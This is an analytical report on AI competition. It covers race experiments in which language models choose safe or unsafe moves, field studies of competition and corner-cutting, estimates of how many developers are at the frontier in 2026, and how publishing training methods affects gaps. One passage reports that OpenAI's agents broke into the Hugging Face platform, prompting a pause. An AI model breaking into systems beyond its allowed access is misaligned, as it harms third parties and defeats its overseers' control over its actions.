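Neither model took steadily more risk as the race got larger. In separate two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe about 14 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55 percent. Adding a third player may therefore have had a large effect on GPT-5.4-nano. But Pham and colleagues did not match the two-player races to the larger ones, so other differences in the set-up could explain the jump.

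The number of players also changes what each player earns. In each round, the players divide a fixed benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each Safe player pays a cost of 1. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 per round with two players, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. The gain from switching to Unsafe while the others stay Safe falls only slightly, from 1.4 with two players to 1.3 with five, but a language model might still react to the prospect of a loss.

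The prize gives a stronger reason to expect more Unsafe choices in larger races. Five players who all choose Safe tie and get 20 each, so any one of them would gain 80 by breaking the tie, compared with 50 in a two-player race. The results for three to five players show no clear effect of this incentive, but there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, which may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

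Pham and colleagues also compared players by position. Some of their prompts gave the company's executive a persona with one of six levels of risk appetite. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe.

| Persona | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Risk-seeking | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

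Trailing players choose Unsafe more often than leaders when no persona is assigned, but leaders choose it more often when players have a risk-seeking persona. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal comes from selection. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so a player who makes them often is likely to be in the lead.

Selection could also explain the pattern without a persona. Players who tie for first place count as leaders, and a player can only fall behind if someone else has already chosen Unsafe. Races in which nobody takes a risk therefore count only toward the leaders' figures, which makes leaders look careful. Without a persona, position makes almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano, whose figures are between 84 and 87 percent in all three positions.

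It is also doubtful whether the models can follow the game. Pham and colleagues asked one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time, updated that state correctly after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. Qwen did not play in the larger races, so these scores only suggest that the two OpenAI models might have similar trouble.

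Qwen's choices also depended on arbitrary labels. Changing the story around the game changed its behaviour when the letter P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, but not when the letters were swapped.

The language models are also not good stand-ins for people. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move accounts for 48 percent of the predictive weight for human players but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. The gap accounts for 14 percent for human players and 44 percent for GPT-5-nano.

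### More rivals

The best field evidence on the number of rivals comes from car emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 licensed garages, dealers and petrol stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Car owners want to pass, and those whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year. A station that passes a car that should fail can therefore hope for years of repair work from its owner. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't attract customers by charging less.

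For each station, Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They controlled for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and area. Each extra station nearby raises the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars pass, slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would have failed now passes. The first nearby competitor has roughly three times the average effect, and the pass rate keeps rising until about the fifth or sixth.

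Further comparisons suggest that stations really are being lenient to keep customers:

- Some stations only test their own organisation's vehicles, so they have no customers to lose. They do not become more lenient when there are other stations nearby.
- Mechanics can manipulate the test more easily for cars from model years before 2001. For these cars, each extra station raises the pass rate by 0.25 points, while for newer cars it has no effect.
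- Owners of luxury cars seldom switch stations, and the number of stations nearby has almost no effect on their pass rate.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead this race to the bottom. Each extra competitor raises the pass rate of a station in its first year by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established station. But with no competitors nearby, a new station's pass rate is 0.96 points lower than an established one's. By these figures, a new station is more lenient than an established one only if it has at least five competitors nearby. The average station has 1.6, so new stations are still the stricter testers in most places.

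The study does not hold closeness fixed, because Bennett and colleagues had no measure of how evenly matched the stations were and the stations chose their own locations. But geographical distance is a rough parallel to closeness. When the researchers counted competitors within a wider radius of each station, each extra competitor had a smaller effect, presumably because customers are less likely to consider a station further away. So even in the best study of the number of competitors, a rival matters mainly if it is near enough to take customers.

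In a laboratory experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015, *No guts, no glory*) varied the number of contestants in tournaments where the best strategy was always to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of subjects followed this strategy in the first rounds. Subjects took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants, and also when they did not learn what the winners had done. The extra risk-taking in larger tournaments was a mistake, since taking no risk was still the best strategy. Nash equilibrium models leave out such mistakes, so they may underestimate the effect of the number of competitors.

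People sometimes try less hard when they have more rivals, as the theory of contests predicts. In *The N-Effect*, Garcia and Tor (2009) told students that they were racing either 10 or 100 others to finish a short quiz. The students worked faster when they thought they had 10 rivals, even though the fastest fifth would win a prize in both cases. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found a similar loss of effort in a study of 9,661 software contests. However, extra contestants made an exceptional solution more likely for problems whose solution was very uncertain.

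Neither study measured corner-cutting. A developer that tries less hard might work more slowly, which could make it safer, or it might test less. The software contests also show that adding contestants can speed up the best result even while the typical contestant tries less hard, and in an AI race the best result sets the pace.

### Closer rivals

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) come nearer to measuring closeness in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*. They used results from 1990 to 2003 in NASCAR's Winston Cup, then the top American stock-car series. They estimated how each driver's chance of crashing in a race depends on "crowding", the number of rivals close enough in the rankings to overtake the driver.

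Bothner and colleagues found that drivers crash more often when lower-ranked rivals threaten their position, and that crowding by rivals just above them has a smaller effect. The threat from below matters most when the rankings change little from race to race. The researchers attribute this to drivers paying more attention to the rivals ranked closest to them.

A Winston Cup race has about forty cars whether the rankings are tight or spread out, so the total number of competitors stays roughly fixed. But crowding reflects both number and closeness, because it counts the rivals within reach. A driver with five rivals close behind is more crowded than a driver with one, even if the nearest rival is equally close in both cases. A crash is also an imperfect sign of recklessness, since another driver may have caused it.

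The greater effect of lower-ranked rivals fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that can see the other teams gives up safety to stay ahead of the second-placed team. It fits less well with the idea that recklessness comes mainly from falling behind. The racing data are more informative here than the two-player experiment, because the drivers were professionals with careers at stake and the effect is not limited to one of several conflicting regressions.

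Credit ratings are another case, although researchers usually describe it as one about the number of competitors. Companies that borrow by issuing bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay, and the companies prefer high ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened to their ratings between 1995 and 2006 as a third agency, Fitch, grew.

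Fitch was hardly a new entrant, since it dates from 1913. Its share of bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, partly because it merged with one agency in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. This growth was mainly an existing competitor catching up, and the mergers reduced the number of agencies.

Fitch's share rose faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare them. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, its rivals rated companies an average of 0.19 steps higher. That is equivalent to raising one company in five by one step, such as from A− to A. In a stricter comparison that followed the same companies over time, the effect was equivalent to raising about one company in nine by one step.

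The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch had a small share of the ratings in an industry, companies with low, "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better, "investment-grade" ratings. When Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had grown as elsewhere, so the ratings probably didn't become less informative because default was harder to predict in those industries.

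Market share is a crude measure of closeness, because an agency can gain share either by matching its rivals' quality or by giving more generous ratings. Fitch's ratings of the same bonds were 0.2 steps higher on average. The study still shows that competition can lower quality without any increase in the number of competitors.

Competition does not always lower quality, and Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which it raised quality. Ratings of insurance companies improved when Standard & Poor's entered a market that previously had only one agency, and competition also improved stock analysts' forecasts. Investors pay for the analysts' work indirectly and learn fairly soon whether a forecast was right. The companies that pay for bond ratings do not necessarily want accurate ones, and a mistake may take ten years to come to light.

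Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of carmakers that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The study combined number and closeness in its measure of competition, which was based partly on each carmaker's market share and partly on the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

Much of the field evidence therefore concerns the number of *close* rivals: stations within two blocks, drivers within reach in the rankings or cars that buyers regard as similar. In theory, economists can treat number and closeness separately. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022), for example, uses both the number of competitors and their relative strength to measure the intensity of competition in a tournament. Field studies usually don't count distant rivals. They therefore give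 little reason to think that a developer far behind would make the leaders less careful, but they did not set out to test this.

### Rivals that scientists expect

Scientists often have to guess how many rivals they have and how close those rivals are to publishing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied races to publish in structural biology, where teams determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their model, a team that spends longer on a protein produces better work but runs a greater risk that another team will publish first. The most promising proteins attract the most teams, so the model predicts that work on them will be the most rushed.

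Two features of the field make this prediction testable. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, explains that the public Protein Data Bank contains standard measures of quality, such as how sharp the picture of the protein is and how well the proposed shape fits the data. Scientists also report when they took their samples to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, so Hill and Stein could see whether several teams were working on the same protein.

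As predicted, the more promising proteins attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and to a lower standard. Hill and Stein estimate that bringing the poorer structures up to standard would cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion for the period since 1971. The pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first, which suggests that the race itself is part of the cause. If the only cause were that promising proteins are harder to study, all scientists should do worse on them to a similar degree.

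The study can't separate the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of their closeness, because a team that expects more rivals will usually also expect the fastest of them to be nearer to finishing. Its results show that people may hurry because of rivals they can't see. AI developers are in a similar position when they know others are training new models but not how good those models will be.

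### What carries over to AI

These settings differ in who wants the corners cut, who suffers as a result and how the rewards are divided.

| Setting | Do customers want leniency? | Who bears the harm? | How concentrated is the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race experiments | No customers | The winner | Mostly one prize |
| Emissions tests | Yes | People who breathe the air | Many customers, shared among stations |
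| Credit ratings | Yes | Investors | Fees, shared among agencies |
| Stock-car racing | No | Drivers | Depends on rank |
| Structural biology | No | Later users of the work | Most of the credit goes to the first team |

AI customers are only partly like the motorists. Some want fewer refusals or earlier access to a new model, and a developer may lose them if it is stricter or slower than its rivals. But businesses also want systems that don't leak their data or delete their files, so competition could make developers more careful about failures that customers notice. The comparison with emissions tests fits best for dangers that customers neither see nor are harmed by. Even then, most customers would be rewarding speed, with the danger as a side effect, whereas a motorist with a dirty car is asking for the danger itself.

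The luxury-car result suggests that how readily customers switch also matters. A close rival puts more pressure on an AI developer if business customers can replace the developer's model in an afternoon than if they have built their products around it.

Credit ratings, like a developer's safety work, are hard for outsiders to judge until something goes wrong. Becker and Milbourn argue that rating agencies stay accurate to protect their reputation, which is worth most when they expect large future profits. Competition reduces those profits and so weakens the reason to be accurate. Applied to AI, this argument covers only failures that a developer would survive, as does the case for waiting to learn from a rival's release.

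In emissions testing, the harm falls almost entirely on outsiders, and a station's main worry is getting caught. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. A developer whose AI caused a global catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else, so it has a reason for caution that a testing station lacks. The racing results show that this may not be enough, since drivers take more risks under pressure even though they may be hurt themselves. But drivers know their risks well from long experience, and no developer has comparable experience of catastrophic failures.

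The largest difference between these fields and AI may be how rewards are divided. A lenient garage gains a few customers, and its competitors stay in business. Scientific races are also less extreme than they seem. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lose a race are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work. If second place in AI is also worth a good deal, evidence from these fields should apply to AI fairly well. If the first developer to succeed gains a decisive strategic advantage, the pressure from a close rival could be much stronger than anything in the field studies, and the experiment in which half a step decides who wins the whole prize would be the better comparison.

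## How many developers are at the AI frontier, and how far apart are they?

In late 2026, three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had released models within about three months of the best one, and the top two were roughly level. At least seven developers were within a year of the best model. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI was alone at the top. Since then, the number of close competitors has grown while the gap between the leaders has shrunk, so it is hard to tell from recent history which change affects how developers behave.

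### The top gap

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a common measure of AI capability, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. About a week later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index.

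Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also put these two first in its own index in November and ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Three weeks earlier, the top model in the index had been Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had opened only to selected users.

The gap at the top used to be much wider. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

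In some of those changes, a developer replaced its own model. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only the times the record passed from one developer to another, and finds 12 by the time the record reached 174. If the first was in February 2024, each lead has lasted a little under three months on average.

The lead can change often even when the gaps between developers are large. Two developers could take turns releasing huge improvements, each moving far ahead for a while. But The Decoder notes that improvements have become smaller as well as more frequent.

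### From points to months

Converting a lead in points into months requires a rate of progress. By Globaia's figures, the best score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record of 169 by five points, which is a lead of about four months at that average rate.

The average rate of improvement may be out of date. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of eight points behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI estimates that they are four months behind. This implies an improvement of two points a month, so a five-point gap would equal only two and a half months.

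OpenAI roughly matched Fable 5.2 in about a week because it was already working on its next model when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A gap converted to time at the average pace of progress can therefore differ from how long the leader could wait before a rival catches up, since it measures only how much progress separates two models.

Another way to measure the lag is to find when the leaders reached the follower's current score. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so an exact match is rare. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways around this: using the nearest earlier model below the follower's score, which overstates the lag; using the nearest one above it, which understates the lag; or fitting a smooth line.

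Figures from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October *Epoch Brief*, show how the two methods differ. On a cybersecurity version of the index, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. The lag in October was therefore seven months by the first method and six by the second. Linear interpolation between GPT-5.4's score in March and the 171 that GPT-6 Astra reached in September also gives a lag of about six months.

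### The followers

The gaps further down the ranking have not shrunk in the same way. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or seven points, slightly less than the figure for 2026. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and every model at the frontier in that time has been American.

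In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate more recent lags. The table shows them beside Epoch's.

| Models | Months behind the best closed or American models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open-weight), December 2026 | About 3 | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon, open-weight), December 2026 | About 6 | Raschka |
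| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

Kimi's three-month lag would be the shortest recorded for a Chinese model if the two indices were comparable. They use different tests, so it is safer to say that the best Chinese developer is between three and seven months behind, depending on the task.

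### Counting developers

How many developers are in the race depends on how far behind the frontier a developer can be and still count. If the limit is three months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, is on the border. A six-month limit adds Amazon, just barely, and probably Elon Musk's xAI. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists xAI with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the four top AI companies. A twelve-month limit adds Z.ai, and perhaps Meta and several more Chinese developers.

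These counts can change with a single release. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157, and GPT-6 Astra, released the same week, scored 169, a gap of six to ten months depending on the rate of progress. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 and cut the gap to one and a half to two and a half months. Google was already in the race before October, since it had been training Argon all along, but a count based on released models missed this.

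The list of companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides a political count of frontier developers. Gan notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, it leaves the race as fast as before in Gan's model. The White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

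Two of the six signatories, Nvidia and Meta, are doubtful as competitors. Nvidia sells chips to other developers and profits from the race whoever is ahead. It also trains models, but a leader that slowed down would hardly fear losing first place to its supplier. Meta competes directly and has the money to come back, but it is missing from Martin's top four. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Amazon are among the nearest followers but are not signatories. Six is therefore about the right number of competitors under a six-month rule, but some of them should be different companies.

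Counting by computing power puts more developers at the frontier. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models by mid-2025, several of them from the same developers. Because the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, more developers pass it each year, including some that are far behind the leaders. Another measure is the number of companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI in 2025, which Bengio and colleagues put at 12.

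| Rule | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months of the best released model | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, perhaps Moonshot AI | 3 or 4 |
| Within six months | Also Amazon and probably xAI | About 6 |
| Within twelve months | Also Z.ai and perhaps Meta and others | At least 7 |
| Signed the Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | 6 |
| Published or updated a safety framework in 2025 | Companies in several countries | 12 |

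Under the three-month rule, the count would have been one for most of the year that GPT-4 led. Two developers, Anthropic and Google, have since joined OpenAI at the frontier. Both were already competing in 2023, so this part of the increase comes from existing developers catching up. New entrants are more common among the followers. Moonshot AI and xAI, for example, were both new companies in 2023.

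The best rule depends on the danger. A leader deciding whether it can risk a delay of a few weeks should look at developers within three months. If the worry is that someone will eventually release a system as dangerous as the leader's without proper safeguards, the twelve-month count is more relevant, because a developer a year behind will have a system as capable as the leader's current one in about a year.

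### What the scores miss

Released models can hide the real gap between developers. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in September 2026, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved a famous mathematical conjecture. Rivals may also have had stronger unreleased models, so the real gap between the leading developers could be larger or smaller than the public one. Even the developers know only about their own unreleased models.

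Which developer is ahead also depends on the benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a newer test of 206 professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering. When Hong graded models on Epoch's own office work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are level on the index. If AI research decides the race, skill at that research matters more than the average score, and the leader in that skill might be a different developer.

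Scores also change after they are first published. Lee's figures for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were 166 and 164. By late October, Epoch had them at 169 and 166, presumably because more test results had come in. The three-point change for GPT-6 Astra is as large as the gap between Google and the leaders that month. If some developers tune their models to well-known tests, those models will look closer to the frontier than they are.

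The United States leads China by more in computing power than in AI models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of seven to one. They also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take about two years to reach the present American level, yet its models are only about seven months behind. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by using chips well, renting them abroad or learning from others' models. If these methods stop working, the gap in capability could widen without any developer leaving the race.

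### What developers say they respond to

Some statements that developers make about rivals depend only on other developers existing, and would make as much sense if the nearest were two years behind. Others depend on rivals being close.

Both kinds of claim appear in the essays of Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that how a company builds AI matters enormously in a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". This is a claim about the existence of other developers. If they will build AI anyway, one company achieves little by abstaining, but its example may improve what they do. Amodei also makes a claim about closeness, in a sentence reproduced by StanislavKrym. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and "rarely more than 6-12 ...".

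Competitive position was already the main obstacle to a slowdown in the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, Amodei (2026) promises that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic would have no such guarantee if it slowed down alone. Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both reason this way, and that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

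Governments make a similar argument about China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Curi and colleagues. His argument holds only if China is close enough to "pull ahead", and a seven-month lag could be read as close enough or too far behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

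Distant rivals can matter commercially too. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) points out that frontier companies have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run. A model six months behind may be good enough for many customers. This pressure grows with the number of open-weight suppliers, even if none of them could ever take the lead.

The companies' safety frameworks turn these concerns into conditions. The companies revise them often, so each clause here belongs to a dated version:

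- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, warns that Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as *Time* reported of its revision in February 2026, promises to delay development if the company's leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

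OpenAI's clause depends on what the least careful capable rival does, so the number of developers close enough to the frontier to build such a system matters. The more of them there are, the likelier it is that one will release it without safeguards. Google DeepMind's condition is also harder to meet when there are more developers to persuade. Anthropic's depends instead on its position relative to its rivals. When two developers are level, each can reasonably deny being ahead, so a promise that binds only the leader may not bind either of them.

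### What developers have done

What developers do is better evidence than the reasons they give, but there are few examples. In the clearest one, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

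Anthropic did this while roughly level with OpenAI, contrary to the simple view that a developer slows down only when it has a lead to give up. Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index.

One possible explanation is that the delay sets Anthropic back less than it seems to. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter suggested that Chinese developers were falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to copy, which would have widened the gap that worried Anthropic most. Raschka's three-month figure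 for Kimi fits poorly with that suggestion.

Amodei says that the danger had grown enough to justify the cost, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says it doesn't always do so.

OpenAI has also responded to danger. Curi and colleagues report that it paused parts of its frontier development in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. This accident prompted the pause, and the number and position of OpenAI's rivals did not change at the time.

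Amodei's plan suggests that Anthropic's position in the race influences what it will commit to alone. In September, the company committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, which barely slows it down, but left limits on the pace of progress to be agreed with other companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A shared speed limit would tend to keep companies in their current order, so a leader might favour one out of caution, self-interest or both.

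None of these cases separates the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of their closeness. For that, we would need to see the same developer make similar decisions with the same rivals at different distances, or with more rivals at the same distance. Anthropic's record is the closest to this, because it delayed one model before ChatGPT set off the commercial race and another in 2026, when a rival was level with it. But models were so much more dangerous by 2026 that we can learn little from the comparison about the effect of the gap.

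## In theory, does publishing training methods add entrants or narrow gaps?

In theory, publishing a training method mainly narrows gaps, because most developers with the computing power, data and staff to use it are already in the race. It adds an entrant only if an outsider was already close to being able to compete. A narrower gap doesn't always make developers less careful, though. In one model, developers that share every finding immediately slow down a great deal, and in another, a leader shares discoveries to keep a rival out of the race.

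### What a published method leaves out

A training method is a procedure for turning computing power and data into a capable model. Few developers can carry out a method at the frontier, even when it is published for anyone to read. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model on a very large number of chips is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers, so a developer that only buys the chips may not get a powerful model.

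Learning from other people's research also takes practice. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, notes that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill they need to keep up with the state of the art. Developers already in the race have more of this skill than outsiders.

Even a developer's own methods don't always produce efficient models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 and found that a single company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they use computing power. Some of that difference comes from models built for special purposes, but the difference also suggests that good methods can produce a poor model.

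The effect of publishing a training method depends on who already has the other resources needed to build a frontier model. A follower with as many chips as the leader and a comparable staff can use the method in its next training run and catch up. A university group with a thousandth of the computing power learns something but doesn't enter the race. An outsider can enter if the method was the only thing it lacked, or if the method saves enough computing power that the outsider can train a frontier model with what it can get.

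### A threefold gain in efficiency

An invented example shows how large these effects could be. *Effective compute* is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If one developer's methods are three times as efficient as another's, the first gets as much from one chip as the second gets from three.

Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, so it triples in about 5.7 months (12 × log₁₀ 3). A leader with a secret method that triples its efficiency is then about 5.7 months ahead of a rival with the same computing power. Publishing the method erases that lead once the rival has used it to train a model.

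The table shows five developers whose methods are equally good except for A's secret.

| Developer | Computing power | Effective compute before publication | Effective compute after | Months behind A before | Months behind A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 300 | 5.7 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 120 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 30 | 17.7 | 12.0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 6 | 26.1 | 20.4 |

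Every follower moves 5.7 months closer to A, and the top gap disappears. The number of competitors may also change. If a developer needs to be within six months of the leader to have a real chance, *n* rises from two to three, because publication brings C within that limit. If C had only 20 units of computing power, it would still be 8.4 months behind after publication, and *n* would stay at two.

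The same gain cuts the cost of reaching any fixed capability to a third. If a model with some dangerous skill used to take $300 million of computing power, it now takes $100 million. Publication adds only developers with budgets between those two amounts, because those with more could already build the model and those with less still can't. The number of new entrants depends on how many developers fall in that range, which could be twenty or none.

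How many months of lead the secret provides depends on how fast the frontier advances. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, the same method would provide a full year of lead.

### A fixed bar and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of greater efficiency, whether it comes from better algorithms or cheaper chips. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the largest investors. As a result, a developer may become able to build last year's best model, but the leaders will have moved on to better ones.

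The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But being able to train such a program for $5 did not make anyone a frontier developer. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, the biggest investors reach each new capability first, smaller companies follow, and individuals can eventually afford it. By then, the biggest investors are well ahead again.

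The basic version of this model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, as when a university group discovers a method and publishes it straight away. In the invented race, such a method would triple the effective compute of all five developers. Its main effect would be to bring more of them past a fixed bar, since every gap would stay the same. When the leader publishes a method it already uses, its rivals gain but it doesn't, so the gaps narrow.

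The number of developers past a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly while the number near the frontier hardly changes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations by the end of 2028, but that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. The forecast covers models rather than developers, and the growth comes from spending on chips rather than publication. Cheaper training methods should produce a similar pattern, though, if the leaders also use them.

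The access effect can also narrow gaps when performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Leaders can't improve much on that, so everyone else catches up. A race towards AI that surpasses people at everything presumably has no such ceiling before the finish. Where developers compete head to head, as in trading or lawsuits, even a tiny remaining advantage may be worth a lot.

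### Why large developers may gain more

Many methods work better at large scale, whereas the invented example assumes that a method triples everyone's efficiency. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers at the frontier of computing power have seen efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while algorithms for small models have improved at closer to the much slower pace of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough training compute to exploit them.

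Suppose the secret method triples efficiency for a developer with 100 units of computing power but raises it by only 50% for one with 10. B still gains 5.7 months on the leader, but D gains only 2.1. Publishing methods like this helps existing rivals catch up much more than it helps outsiders enter.

They are also hard to recognise in small experiments, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out, so a developer may have to use a lot of computing power to find out whether an idea works. Just learning which ideas the leader relies on could therefore save a well-equipped follower several expensive failures.

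Mertens and colleagues find that computing power accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The best model in the last part of their data used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as the best model in the first part, while methods that spread across the whole field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The computing power needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

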